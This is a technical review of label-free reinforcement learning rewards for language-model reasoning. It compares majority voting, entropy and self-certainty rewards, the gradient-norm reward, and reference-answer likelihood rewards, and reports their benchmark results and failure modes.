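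At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabeled the rollouts with the original model's majority answers. These labels were nearly as accurate as the current majority answers (33% against 35%), but they produced only 63% of the true-label update, compared with 98% for a fresh vote. Shafayat and colleagues, however, found that fixed labels from the original model worked about as well as fresh votes. The two findings may be compatible, since most of the shortfall was in the length of the step, and a shorter step in roughly the right direction mainly slows training.

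The theory fits training on thousands of varied questions better than it fits the AIME result that raised the question. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the shared part of the true gradients becomes larger than the question-specific part at roughly 40 to 50 questions, and AIME 2024 has only 30. In a batch of 8, a question's own gradient accounted for 3% to 30% of the change in its output, depending on the model. TTRL also trained on the same 30 questions for 80 episodes, and Wilson and colleagues say errors may accumulate when questions are repeated.

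### Training on wrong majorities alone

He et al. tested a case with almost no correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones. They sampled 64 responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base to each problem in a collection of about 17,000 and looked for problems where the majority answer was wrong but had more than 40% of the votes. They trained the model on 32 of these problems, taking a fresh vote over eight rollouts each time. One or two of the 32 majority answers were correct in a few early steps, but none were after step 100. The rollouts increasingly agreed on wrong answers, yet the model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 rose.

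He et al. suggest that training on such a small set changes the model only locally, so it memorizes 32 wrong answers without losing its general ability. That would explain why the scores didn't fall, but not why they rose. The cancellation argument from Wilson et al. doesn't fully explain the rise either, because 32 questions is a small batch and nearly every label was wrong.

In their measurements, the majority-vote gradients had an average cosine of 0.009 even on questions with wrong majorities, so they had something in common. Part of this may be that they train the model to finish its solution and state the answer in the required format. A response without a readable answer can't match the majority, so it gets a reward of 0 whether the label is right or wrong. In Wilson and colleagues' true-label run, the share of Qwen3-4B-Base's responses with a readable answer rose from 67% at the start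 to 84% by step 8. A similar change could have raised scores in He and colleagues' experiment, though they did not test this.

He and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that separates the effect of training on the trained problem from its effect on other problems. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on one MATH-500 problem at a time, rewarding low entropy instead of agreement with a vote. On 22 of 25 problems, the model's most probable response stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. Two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. They then trained on six problems where the highest-reward response was mostly wrong, again one at a time, and tested the model on two others. Its answers to both changed from wrong to right.

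This evidence for transfer is weaker than it looks. The two test problems were the same two that had changed from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly. The model's most confident responses to those problems were already usually correct, so almost any training that increased its confidence might have corrected its answers. The experiment still shows that wrong answers on one problem can accompany improvement on another.

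The outcome can be much worse on the questions the model trains on. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025, where almost none of its majority answers were correct. Agreement among the rollouts rose to nearly 100%, but the labels stayed wrong, and accuracy on the same questions fell from 0.8% to zero.

Lin and colleagues saw the same process in a model that initially gave some correct answers. They followed the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at or never solved. Early in training, the correct answer won the majority vote on these problems about 58% of the time, but by the final third it almost never did. While the majority answer was changing often from step to step, 41.1% of the sampled responses were correct, compared with 3.3% once it settled. The model recovered on few of the problems it had got worse at.

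## How do perplexity, entropy and self-certainty work as rewards?

Confidence rewards score each rollout using the model's own probabilities instead of a vote. They rely on the assumption that a model tends to be more confident when it is right. In May 2025, a month after TTRL, four research teams published methods of this kind.

### Four measures of confidence

Suppose a rollout has T tokens. At step t, the model gives every token v in its vocabulary V a probability q_t(v), and p_t is the probability of the token it actually wrote. The main scores are:

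- Sequence probability: p_1 × p_2 × … × p_T
- Average log-probability: (log p_1 + … + log p_T) / T
- Negative entropy: −(H_1 + … + H_T) / T, where H_t = −Σ_v q_t(v) log q_t(v)
- Self-certainty: (C_1 + … + C_T) / T, where C_t = −(1/|V|) Σ_v log(|V| q_t(v))

Sequence probability and average log-probability depend only on the tokens in the rollout. The average log-probability is the log of the sequence probability, divided by the number of tokens. It is also the negative log of perplexity, so a rollout with a higher average log-probability has a lower perplexity.

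Entropy and self-certainty use the whole next-token distribution at each step. The average of log p_t over many draws of the token at step t is −H_t, but the two can differ in a single rollout. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 whichever token is drawn, but the log-probability is −0.11 for the likely token and −2.30 for the unlikely one. Perplexity therefore penalizes a rollout for containing an unlikely token, while the entropy penalty depends on how widely probability was spread across the possible tokens at each step.

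Negative entropy and self-certainty both measure how far the model's distribution is from uniform, but they weight the tokens differently. Entropy weights each token by its probability, so tokens that the model would almost never write hardly count. Self-certainty weights all tokens equally. In a vocabulary of four tokens, for example, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.17 and a self-certainty of 2.08. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.0998, 0.0001 and 0.0001 give a higher entropy, 0.33, but also a higher self-certainty, 3.82. The second distribution is therefore less confident when measured by entropy but more confident when measured by self-certainty. Qwen2.5 models have a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so their self-certainty depends mostly on how close to zero the probabilities of very unlikely tokens are.

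### The effect of length

Sequence probability shrinks with every token because each token's probability is below 1. A rollout of 10 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a sequence probability of 0.107, while one of 100 tokens at 0.95 has 0.006, so the short rollout scores higher. Their perplexities are 1.25 and 1.05, so the long rollout does better on perplexity, where lower is better. If these two rollouts formed a GRPO group, switching from one score to the other would swap their advantages of +1 and −1.

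Dividing by length lets the model lower its perplexity by adding predictable text. If the short rollout continued for another 100 tokens at probability 0.99 each, perhaps by repeating itself, its perplexity would drop from 1.25 to 1.03 with the same answer. When Zhao, Kang and colleagues trained small Qwen2.5 models on each version in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), responses became very short with the raw log-probability and very long with the average.

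Entropy rewards can also be summed or averaged over tokens. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sums the entropies of all the tokens, which tends to lower the reward of a longer response. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) averages them. Zhao and colleagues chose self-certainty partly because earlier work on best-of-N selection had found it less biased toward long responses than perplexity or entropy.

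### Scoring every rollout or picking one

Perplexity can be used either to score every rollout directly or only to pick the one with the lowest perplexity as the group's pseudo-reference.

In the earlier group of eight (four 12s, three 7s and a 30), suppose the rollout with the lowest perplexity is one of the 7s. Selecting it rewards all three 7s and penalizes the other five rollouts, however confident the model was in each of them. Direct scoring ignores the answers, so two rollouts that both end in 7 can get advantages of opposite sign because one has less predictable wording.

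Picking uses perplexity for a single decision per group, so it gives the model less reason to make all its writing predictable. But it puts a lot of weight on that decision, and a confidently wrong rollout can set the target for the whole group. Jayalath and colleagues tested this rule on HealthBench, with a judge to compare the replies. The four methods from May 2025 all use confidence directly. (Researchers also measure the perplexity of a known correct answer, but that brings the answer key back into the reward.)

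When all the rollouts agree, a vote provides no training signal, but direct scores usually still do. Confidence scores almost always differ a little between rollouts, and GRPO magnifies small differences by dividing by the standard deviation. Four rollouts with average log-probabilities of −0.20, −0.21, −0.22 and −0.23 get advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same as if the gaps were a hundred times wider. Even if all four rollouts are correct, the update makes two of them less likely. The model can therefore keep learning from questions that a vote would skip, but those updates don't depend on which answer is right.

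### The first experiments

Prabhudesai and colleagues named their method RENT and used negative entropy as the only reward. They trained models from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families and reported improvements on mathematics and science benchmarks. As with TTRL, they trained on the test questions without their answers, except for GSM8K.

Confidence in the last part of the response tracked accuracy best, while confidence in the tokens of the final answer alone tracked it poorly. This is probably because the reasoning has usually determined the answer by the time the model writes it down. A model that has just derived "so x = 7" will assign almost all the probability to 7 as the next number, whether or not the derivation was sound.

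Agarwal and colleagues kept training and test questions apart. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 35,000 math problems and Eurus-2-7B-SFT on 25,000 programming problems, with four rollouts per problem. Rewarding low token entropy raised the average over five math benchmarks from 24.9% to 42.9%, and rewarding the log of the sequence probability raised it to 41.6%. With the true answers, GRPO reached 42.1% and RLOO, a similar algorithm, reached 43.9%. The entropy reward also improved code, where there is no short answer to vote on, raising scores from 26.1% to 29.5% on LeetCode and from 18.4% to 24.5% on LiveCodeBench. However, the team used a validation set to decide when to stop each run, so they presumably still needed some correct answers.

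Zhao and colleagues' method, Intuitor, replaces the usual reward in the GRPO formula with self-certainty and changes nothing else. They trained on 7,500 MATH problems, with seven rollouts per problem for the smaller models. The table compares Intuitor's MATH-500 scores, in percent, with those from training on the true answers.

| Model | Before training | Self-certainty reward | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|
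| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0 | 53.0 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.4 | 77.0 | 75.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6 | 47.6 | 49.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 30.2 | 37.2 | 37.4 |

The largest gain, for Qwen2.5-1.5B, is the weakest evidence of improved mathematical ability, because the model initially responded to chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense and training mostly taught it to write coherently. The OLMo result is more useful because that model's training data is public, so it is easier to rule out that the model had already seen the test questions.

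Intuitor's most surprising result was that training only on math made a small model better at code. Qwen2.5-3B improved from 9.3% to 15.3% on LiveCodeBench, but fell to 8.5% when trained on the true math answers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that self-certainty helps because it rewards the whole line of reasoning, and they observed that the model began to reason in ordinary language before writing code. Larger models didn't show this advantage. Qwen2.5-7B scored 19.0% with self-certainty and 20.0% with the true answers, and the 14-billion-parameter model scored about 30% with either.

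The method was also sensitive to its settings. With the original settings, training on the larger models broke down at the start, and Zhao and colleagues had to simplify the prompt, lower the learning rate and sample 16 rollouts per problem. Llama-3.2-3B-Base, which had no chat training, stayed at near-zero accuracy.

### Training on a single prompt

In *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) used entropy as an ordinary training loss instead of a reward. Training with a reward treats each rollout's entropy as a fixed number and makes low-entropy rollouts more likely, while a loss directly adjusts the weights to make the model more certain at every token it has just written. They sampled responses to one math problem and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them for 10 steps. Its MATH-500 score rose from 53.0% to 78.8%, and its average over six math, logic and coding benchmarks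 rose from 29.2% to 51.1%.

These are close to best-case numbers. Scores varied by up to a factor of two between runs that differed only in their random seed, and Gao and colleagues chose a sampling temperature partly because its wider spread of scores allowed a higher peak. The loss never uses correct answers, but they used them to choose a problem that the model solved only some of the time. Average accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 23.6% to 24.3%.

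A model can't learn much mathematics from ten steps on a single problem. Gao and colleagues conclude that minimizing entropy mainly reshapes the model's existing distribution, and found that accuracy began to fall after about step 10 even though the loss was still improving. A later version, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning*, reports substantial gains for a 7-billion-parameter model that the team pretrained from scratch on data with test questions removed, so contamination can't fully explain the method's gains.

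In *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, Tianle Wang discusses a run in which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved greatly on MATH-500 when training increased its entropy, with no reward for correct answers. If both raising and lowering a model's confidence can improve it, the improvement is weak evidence that confidence identifies the right answers.

### The gradient-norm reward

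A year later, Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, proposed a score that depends on the model's weights as well as its output probabilities. They take the log of a rollout's perplexity and compute its gradient g, which describes how that number would respond to a small change in each weight. A rollout with a shorter gradient gets a higher score:

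S = −√T × ‖g‖

The size of the gradient is partly another measure of the model's confidence. The model turns a raw score for each possible token into a probability, and the gradient with respect to those scores is close to zero when the model gave the token it wrote a probability near 1. The full gradient also depends on the model's internal layers and on how much the contributions of different tokens cancel.

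The factor √T corrects for that cancellation, which increases with the number of tokens and gives longer rollouts smaller gradients regardless of their quality. In Wen and colleagues' runs, the gradient norm was about 180 for responses of 250 tokens and about 90 for responses of 1,000 tokens. Multiplying by √T gives about 2,850 in both cases. Without the correction, Qwen2.5-3B learned to write ever longer responses, and its GSM8K accuracy fell to almost zero.

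Their method, VIGOR, then replaces the scores in each group with ranks spaced evenly from −1 for the worst rollout to +1 for the best. Training on MATH with VIGOR raised Qwen2.5-7B's average over GSM8K, MATH-500 and AMC from 42.6% to 69.8%, compared with 66.5% for Intuitor and 67.1% for a reward based on the true answers. Most of the lead over Intuitor came from AMC, and the two methods tied on MATH-500 at 76.2%. The model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 47.2% to 43.1% with VIGOR and by about as much with the other two rewards.

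### Does confidence track correctness?

GRPO only compares rollouts for the same question, so confidence has to distinguish correct rollouts from incorrect ones within that group. A correlation between confidence and correctness across a whole benchmark can be misleading, because models tend to be both confident and correct on easy questions. That would produce a strong correlation even if confidence were useless for choosing between two responses to a hard question.

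Wen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence because they ranked eight rollouts for each problem by gradient norm and checked the accuracy at every rank. After 10 training steps on Qwen2.5-3B, the top-ranked rollouts were correct 70.5% of the time and the bottom-ranked ones 52.7%, with a steady decline in between. After 20 steps, the figures were 72.3% and 63.4%. The signal is therefore real but modest, since the top-ranked rollout was about 7 points more accurate than the average one at step 10 and between 4 and 5 points more accurate at step 20. It is still stronger than the signal Wang, Wei and colleagues found in PaLM-540B, whose probabilities hardly distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

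The evidence conflicts on whether confidence still distinguishes correct from incorrect responses once it becomes the reward. Zhao and colleagues found that the gap in self-certainty between correct and incorrect responses on MATH-500 was larger after Intuitor training than after training on the true answers. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports the opposite for code. After 105 steps of self-certainty training, the model had become more confident in both correct and incorrect programs, and the gap in confidence between them was smaller than in a model trained with GRPO on verified rewards. The difference may come from the task or the length of training, since Zhao and colleagues' main run lasted only about 58 updates.

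A model can become more confident in its wrong answers even when the reward comes from an answer key. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) tracked entropy at the tokens where a response commits to one direction or another. Entropy started at about 1.6 and fell for all responses, but it fell faster and ended lower for the incorrect ones. By then, a confidence reward based on those tokens would favor the incorrect responses.

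Whether the assumption holds also depends on the model and the task. When Agarwal and colleagues applied their entropy reward to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, its MATH-500 score rose from 40.6% to 41.0%, while training on the true answers raised it to 52.0%. They also tried the reward on a task in which the model reads statements about a person's values and predicts how that person would respond to a new situation, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed at about 66%. Its confidence presumably reflected what most people tend to think, which is little help in predicting an individual.

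He and colleagues explain this dependence theoretically by showing that all rewards of this kind push the model toward a sharper version of its initial distribution. Training therefore helps when the model's initial confidence aligns with correctness and does serious damage when it does not.

### Where the average hides the problem

In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) documented an extreme failure of average self-certainty as a reward. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor, its self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 between steps 30 and 80, while its accuracy on MATH validation problems fell from 73.4% to zero. In one response, the model left 142 out of a list of the divisors of 284, although it had already calculated that 284/2 = 142, and then checked the incomplete list repeatedly. Its self-certainty on this problem was higher at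 the end of training than at the model's best checkpoint.

They also constructed a small example of how the same reward can help at first and then do harm. A model chooses among three lines of reasoning. It starts with an 80% chance of taking a wrong line with low self-certainty, a 19% chance of taking the correct line with moderate self-certainty, and a 1% chance of taking another wrong line with very high self-certainty. As training continues, a parameter θ grows from zero, and the three probabilities become proportional to

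0.80, 0.19e^θ and 0.01e^(2θ)

At first, probability shifts mostly from the hesitant wrong line to the correct one, and the chance of a correct response rises from 19% to about 52%. Probability then shifts to the confident wrong line, and the chance of a correct response falls toward zero while average self-certainty keeps rising.

Lu and colleagues suspected that averaging self-certainty over the whole response caused part of the problem, since very high certainty at some tokens can hide low certainty at others. They sorted the tokens in each response by self-certainty and trained on different parts of the ranking. Rewarding only the most certain tenth gave quick gains followed by a large decline. Rewarding only the least certain tenth preserved more of the early improvement.

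Their own method, Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), compares responses across the whole ranking:

1. For each response, it sorts the tokens by self-certainty and averages them in ten windows of 100 tokens, from the most certain to the least.
2. One response beats another if it has the higher average in at least eight of the ten windows.
3. A response gets a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the other eligible responses, and 0 otherwise.

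The method skips responses shorter than 550 tokens and groups whose rewards are all the same. Lu and colleagues trained three models on MATH and averaged their accuracy, in percent, over 12 math and science benchmarks. They evaluated SIF at the end of training and the other methods at the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy, so the comparison should favor the other methods.

| Reward | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen3-1.7B |
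|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.7 | 24.0 | 39.2 |
| Intuitor | 24.9 | 34.5 | 43.5 |
| VIGOR | 21.6 | 34.9 | 41.9 |
| SIF | 26.2 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
| True answers | 27.6 | 36.1 | 43.8 |

SIF did better than the other two confidence rewards on all three models, and VIGOR made the Llama model worse than before training. SIF also did better than rewards based on the true answers on both Qwen models. A confidence score can't contain more information about correctness than the answer key, so this lead must come from something else, such as which responses the method includes in the update or how well the shared training settings suited each reward.

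Two further tests by Lu and colleagues on Qwen3-1.7B help separate these possibilities. In one, they gave a reward of 1 to the two responses with the highest average self-certainty and 0 to the rest, which makes the reward yes-or-no without using the ten windows. Accuracy peaked at 75.9% and ended at 6.1%, so a yes-or-no reward alone did not prevent the decline. In the other, they kept Intuitor's reward but removed responses under 550 tokens. Accuracy ended at 65.2%, compared with 62.7% for plain Intuitor and 72.7% for SIF, so the length limit accounts for only a small part of the improvement.

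## What changes when perplexity is measured on a known answer?

Some perplexity rewards require a reference answer that is known to be correct. The model writes its reasoning, the training software appends the reference answer, and the reward depends on how much probability the model assigns to that answer. With the rewards in the previous section, a model could earn a high reward by reasoning confidently toward a wrong answer. Here, the same reasoning earns a low reward because it makes the reference answer improbable. Yang and colleagues therefore treat rewards that use a reference answer as a separate source of supervision from the model's own certainty.

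These methods still need someone to supply a reference answer, but they don't need a program or judge to compare answers during training. That makes them useful for questions whose answers people can phrase in many ways. They also take little compute, since the model only has to process the reference answer in a single pass. In *NOVER* (2025), this step took about 5% of the training time.

### The probability of the reference

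In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced VeriFree, which uses the probability itself as the reward. For a question x, reasoning z and reference answer a*, the reward is

R = π(a* | x, z)

where π is the policy. If the reference has several tokens, R is the product of their probabilities.

In ordinary RLVR, the model also samples an answer after the reasoning z, and a program checks it. If z gives the reference answer a probability of 0.8, the reward is 1 about 80% of the time and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.8 and its variance is 0.16. VeriFree gives the same reasoning a reward of 0.8 every time. It still samples the reasoning, but it doesn't sample an answer. Zhou and colleagues prove that the variance of the gradient is therefore never higher than with sampling and checking, assuming that only one string counts as correct.

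VeriFree also trains the model directly to write the reference answer after its reasoning. It weights this part of the update by R, the probability the model assigns to the reference answer given that reasoning. Zhou and colleagues give the example of reasoning that ends with "7 apples" when the answer is 6. Training the model to write 6 there would teach it to contradict its own reasoning, but the weight is small because 6 is improbable after "7 apples".

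They trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many fields, all with reference answers shorter than seven tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro rose from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% when a separate trained model checked the answers. At the two smaller sizes, the methods scored within half a point of each other. Removing the checker therefore lowered scores very little, if at all, when the reference answers were short.

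### Averages and ranks

The limit of seven tokens was necessary because a single improbable token can make the product of the probabilities very small. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the token probabilities instead. It compares a reference answer with token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 to one with 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9. The second product is five times the first, but the averages are 0.54 and 0.55. Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.4% on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems to science problems, when trained with the average, and 33.5% when trained with the likelihood of the whole sequence.

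RLPR also subtracts the reference answer's score without any reasoning, then sets negative results to zero. In a GRPO group, the subtraction alone would have no effect because it lowers every reward by the same amount. Any benefit must come from setting negative results to zero, which gives the same reward to all reasoning that made the reference less probable. Without this step, the TheoremQA score fell by 2.7 points.

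Yu and colleagues also had people label responses as correct or incorrect and measured how often each reward ranked a correct response above an incorrect one, where chance is 0.5. On general questions, a rule-based checker scored 0.61 and a trained checker model scored 0.69. The average-probability reward scored about 0.90, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in reward checkers.

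NOVER computes the perplexity of the reference but uses only the order of the rollouts within the group:

1. It computes the log-perplexity of the reference after each rollout's reasoning and divides it by 1 plus the log of the number of reasoning tokens.
2. It ranks the rollouts from lowest to highest perplexity. For tasks with an objective answer, only the best gets a reward of 1. For open-ended tasks, the rollout ranked r out of n gets (n − r + 1)/n.
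3. It adds an efficiency reward, the share of the other rollouts that have both higher perplexity and longer reasoning.
4. It gives neither reward to a rollout in the wrong format.

In this example, the reference answer is the single token "12", and the ranking follows the open-ended version. The perplexities don't include the length adjustment, which doesn't change the order here.

| Rollout | Reasoning tokens | Probability of "12" | Log-probability | Perplexity | Rank reward | Efficiency reward |
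|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 0.80 | −0.22 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| B | 100 | 0.40 | −0.92 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| C | 300 | 0.10 | −2.30 | 10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| D | 50 | 0.01 | −4.61 | 100 | 0.25 | 0 |

Rollout C is the only one that A and B each beat on both perplexity and length. Rollout D is the shortest, but it gets no efficiency reward because it has the highest perplexity.

The length adjustment favors longer reasoning when the reference is equally probable, and the efficiency reward counteracts this. With only the format and rank rewards, some runs produced long, garbled reasoning and others reduced the reasoning to a keyword. The full method was stable. It also scores the reference with a slower-changing copy of the policy.

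*NOVER* reports that its method raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score over seven datasets, including story writing and translation, from 31.1% to 47.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same references reached 38.9%. Fine-tuning did better on questions with false premises, scoring 29.7% against 23.4%. The model rarely rejected a false premise by itself, so NOVER had few such responses to reward, whereas fine-tuning showed it examples.

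### Probability or log-probability?

These methods used different data and settings, so their scores don't reveal which formula works best. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) tested the formulas under the same conditions in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five rewards based on the reference:

- Probability: π(a* | x, z), as in VeriFree
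- Average probability: the mean of the reference's token probabilities, as in RLPR
- Log-probability: log π(a* | x, z)
- Average log-probability: the same, per token of the reference
- JEPO: the log of the average probability across the group

*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces JEPO, which aims to raise the log of the model's probability of giving the reference answer. That probability is the average of π(a* | x, z) over all the reasoning z the model might write. For the four rollouts above, the average probability is 0.33 and its log is −1.12, while the average of the four logs is −2.01. JEPO credits each rollout with the change it makes to the log of the group's average probability, which is +0.66 for A and −0.28 for D. Comparing each rollout's log-probability with the average of the other three would instead give A +2.38 and D −3.46. JEPO therefore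 penalizes a bad rollout much less than this comparison would when another rollout in the group is good.

The table shows results on MATH with 32 rollouts per question. "Top" is accuracy in percent when the model always takes its most probable token, and "sampled" is accuracy with random sampling. In the "checked answer" row, the reward depends on whether a sampled answer exactly matches the reference.

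| Training | Llama top | Llama sampled | Llama perplexity | Qwen top | Qwen sampled | Qwen perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 10.8 | 67.29 | 21.2 | 16.6 | 8.92 |
| Checked answer | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.87 | 55.9 | 55.4 | 8.25 |
| Probability | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.14 | 56.5 | 53.3 | 5.85 |
| Average probability | 44.0 | 38.4 | 2.95 | 57.4 | 47.3 | 1.97 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.21 | 56.8 | 44.2 | 1.55 |
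| Average log-probability | 43.7 | 34.8 | 2.25 | 56.1 | 42.5 | 1.64 |
| Fine-tuning without reasoning | 14.4 | 10.0 | 2.63 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 1.99 |

Models trained with any of the reinforcement-learning rewards reached nearly the same top accuracy. Kwiatkowski and colleagues report a small advantage for the likelihood rewards over checked answers, but on DeepScaleR, a larger set of math problems, Qwen scored slightly lower with log-probability (37.9%) than with checked answers (38.3%). With two runs per setting, differences this small are weak evidence that either reward is better.

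The gains over the untrained models are also partly artificial. Zuo and colleagues measured 43.9% on MATH-500 for the same Llama model before training, about what Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured after training. Kwiatkowski's team required an exact match inside specified tags, so much of the improvement probably came from learning the format.

The larger differences are in perplexity, measured here on the reference answers. Suppose one model gives the reference a probability of 0.5 on each of two questions, while another gives it 0.99 on one and 0.01 on the other. Both models get the same average reward if the reward is the probability, but their perplexities are 2 and about 10. A probability reward also gives almost no incentive to improve on questions where the reference is very unlikely, since raising its probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 adds less than 0.01 to the reward. The same change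 raises the log-probability reward by 4.6, so training with that reward discourages the model from assigning very low probabilities to correct answers.

Log-probability training achieves low perplexity without losing top accuracy, but the model loses accuracy when it samples at random. Training leaves some probability on several plausible answers, so sampling sometimes picks a wrong one. For Qwen on MATH, sampled accuracy was 44.2%, compared with 55.4% for checked answers.

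Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran JEPO with only four rollouts per question, and its top accuracy for Qwen on MATH was 54.0%, compared with 51.7% for log-probability. On DeepScaleR, the two methods were within a point of each other for both models. The researchers concluded that JEPO's extra complexity wasn't worth it.

### Long answers

A long reference answer has a very low probability. At a perplexity of 3 per token, a 100-token reference has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸, so good and bad reasoning both get a reward of almost zero. Kwiatkowski and colleagues confirmed this problem on NuminaProof, a collection of mathematical proofs, where probability rewards left the perplexity of both Qwen and Llama unchanged. On Alpaca, a set of general instructions with mostly long answers, the same rewards slightly improved Qwen's perplexity and made Llama's worse.

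Log-probability rewards lowered Llama's perplexity from 3.62 to 3.04 on the proofs and from 3.85 to 2.56 on Alpaca, but fine-tuning on the references without reasoning gave the same results. Average probability, average log-probability and JEPO also came within 0.03 of fine-tuning for both models.

The results match because the models had almost stopped reasoning. Llama's average reasoning on the proofs shrank from 474 tokens to 9, including the formatting. Before training, longer reasoning on a given question tended to make the reference answer less probable, so the reward initially favored shorter reasoning. On the short math problems, the reasoning grew long again later in training, but on long answers it stayed short. Penalties for short reasoning kept it longer but worsened the predictions. Teaching the model beforehand to write reference answers after its own reasoning also helped preserve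 some of it, but the final perplexity was only about as good as with fine-tuning.

Tang and colleagues found that JEPO eventually beat fine-tuning on proofs, but only after roughly ten times as much training, so reasoning may help with long answers if the model trains for much longer. Both teams measured how well a model predicted the reference proofs, which is a poor measure of whether it can write a valid proof. The NOVER experiments graded the model's own answers, and reasoning beat fine-tuning. However, most of those datasets had only about 2,000 training examples, compared with about 50,000 in each of Kwiatkowski and colleagues' long-answer datasets, so the fine-tuning baseline may have been weaker.

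### Credit for individual tokens

All these rewards give the same advantage to every reasoning token in a rollout. In *GeneralThinker*, Piao and Park (2026) start from the log-probability reward and then use the reference a second time. They add the correct answer to the prompt and measure how probable each reasoning token becomes, compared with its probability under the frozen starting model without the answer. If a rollout's advantage is A, token t gets

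A_t = A + 0.1 × |A| × w_t

where w_t lies between −1 and 1 and is higher for tokens that fit the answer better. With A = 1, the tokens get advantages between 0.9 and 1.1, so the adjustment can never turn credit into blame.

Piao and Park trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on about 21,000 questions. On seven math and science benchmarks, the model averaged 31.5% with either a correct-or-incorrect reward or the plain log-probability reward, and 34.0% with the full method, which includes the token adjustment. On four general benchmarks, it averaged 34.6% with the correct-or-incorrect reward, 36.4% with plain log-probability and 37.0% with the full method. The log-probability reward therefore helped on general questions, where exact matching is less reliable, but the evidence for the token adjustment is weaker. More than half of the full method's lead over plain log-probability in math and science came from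 one competition test, AMC 2023, where it solved four more of the 40 problems. The full method's general average also fell below that of the plain reward when the factor of 0.1 was changed, to 34.5% with a factor of 0.05 and 35.0% with 0.2.

### One reference for many good answers

If the reference is "8/5" and the reasoning leads the model to write "1.6", the model may assign the reference a very low probability even though the reasoning is correct. *Checking the Checkers* describes this as a trade-off in which VeriFree avoids a checker model's mistake of accepting wrong answers but, like exact matching, fails to credit correct answers in a different form. In principle, the reward could add up the probabilities of all acceptable answers, but Tang and colleagues point out that listing them is usually impractical. When Zhou and colleagues added equivalent answers for math problems, accuracy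 improved only slightly. That result is weak evidence about prose, where a good answer can differ from the reference in almost every word.

*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) offers a partial solution. The model first writes its own answer, and the reward is the probability it assigns to the reference given that answer. After writing "1.6", a model may well assign a high probability to "8/5" as a restatement. However, the reward depends on the model assigning high probability to equivalent answers, and it still favors answers close to the one reference.

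Long references also weaken the signal. When the model predicts a token near the end of a reference, it already has the preceding tokens as context, so its own reasoning adds little. Suppose only 5 of 200 tokens depend on the reasoning, and good reasoning raises the probability of each from 0.1 to 0.9. The average probability over the whole reference rises by 0.02. A similar average change in the other 195 tokens, perhaps because the reasoning used a different style, could hide the improvement. The total log-probability avoids dividing by 200, but it still includes the variation from the other tokens.

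## Why can majority voting not be applied to qualitative answers?

A majority vote needs no reference answer, but it counts identical answers, and two replies to an open-ended question are almost never identical. Open-ended questions are common. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o sort short English questions that people had asked a chatbot. It classed 26,070 as open-ended and only 8,817 as having a single valid answer.

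### What a vote needs

Majority voting works as a reward when four things are true:

1. A rule can extract a final answer from each rollout.
2. An equality test can sort the answers into groups, with each answer in exactly one group.
3. Answers repeat often enough for one group to stand out.
4. Being common is a sign of being good.

He et al. argue that voting rewards can't be used for many general tasks because these tasks lack suitable extractors and comparison rules. They also note that all these methods assume agreement is linked to correctness.

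*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) trains without labels and adds a separate reward for putting a readable answer inside a box, so that the answer is easier to extract. A reply to a patient has no single part that could go in the box, because the advice, the warnings and the tone are all part of the answer. Software could extract one point, such as whether the reply recommends seeing a doctor, and take a vote on that, but the reward would then not depend on anything else in the reply.

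### Eight replies about mild hypertension

Jayalath and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to manage mild hypertension. Suppose the model writes eight replies. One starts with salt, another with exercise, a third with reassurance that the condition is common, and the rest give much the same advice in other words. All eight may be good, but no two match, so each gets one vote and there is no majority.

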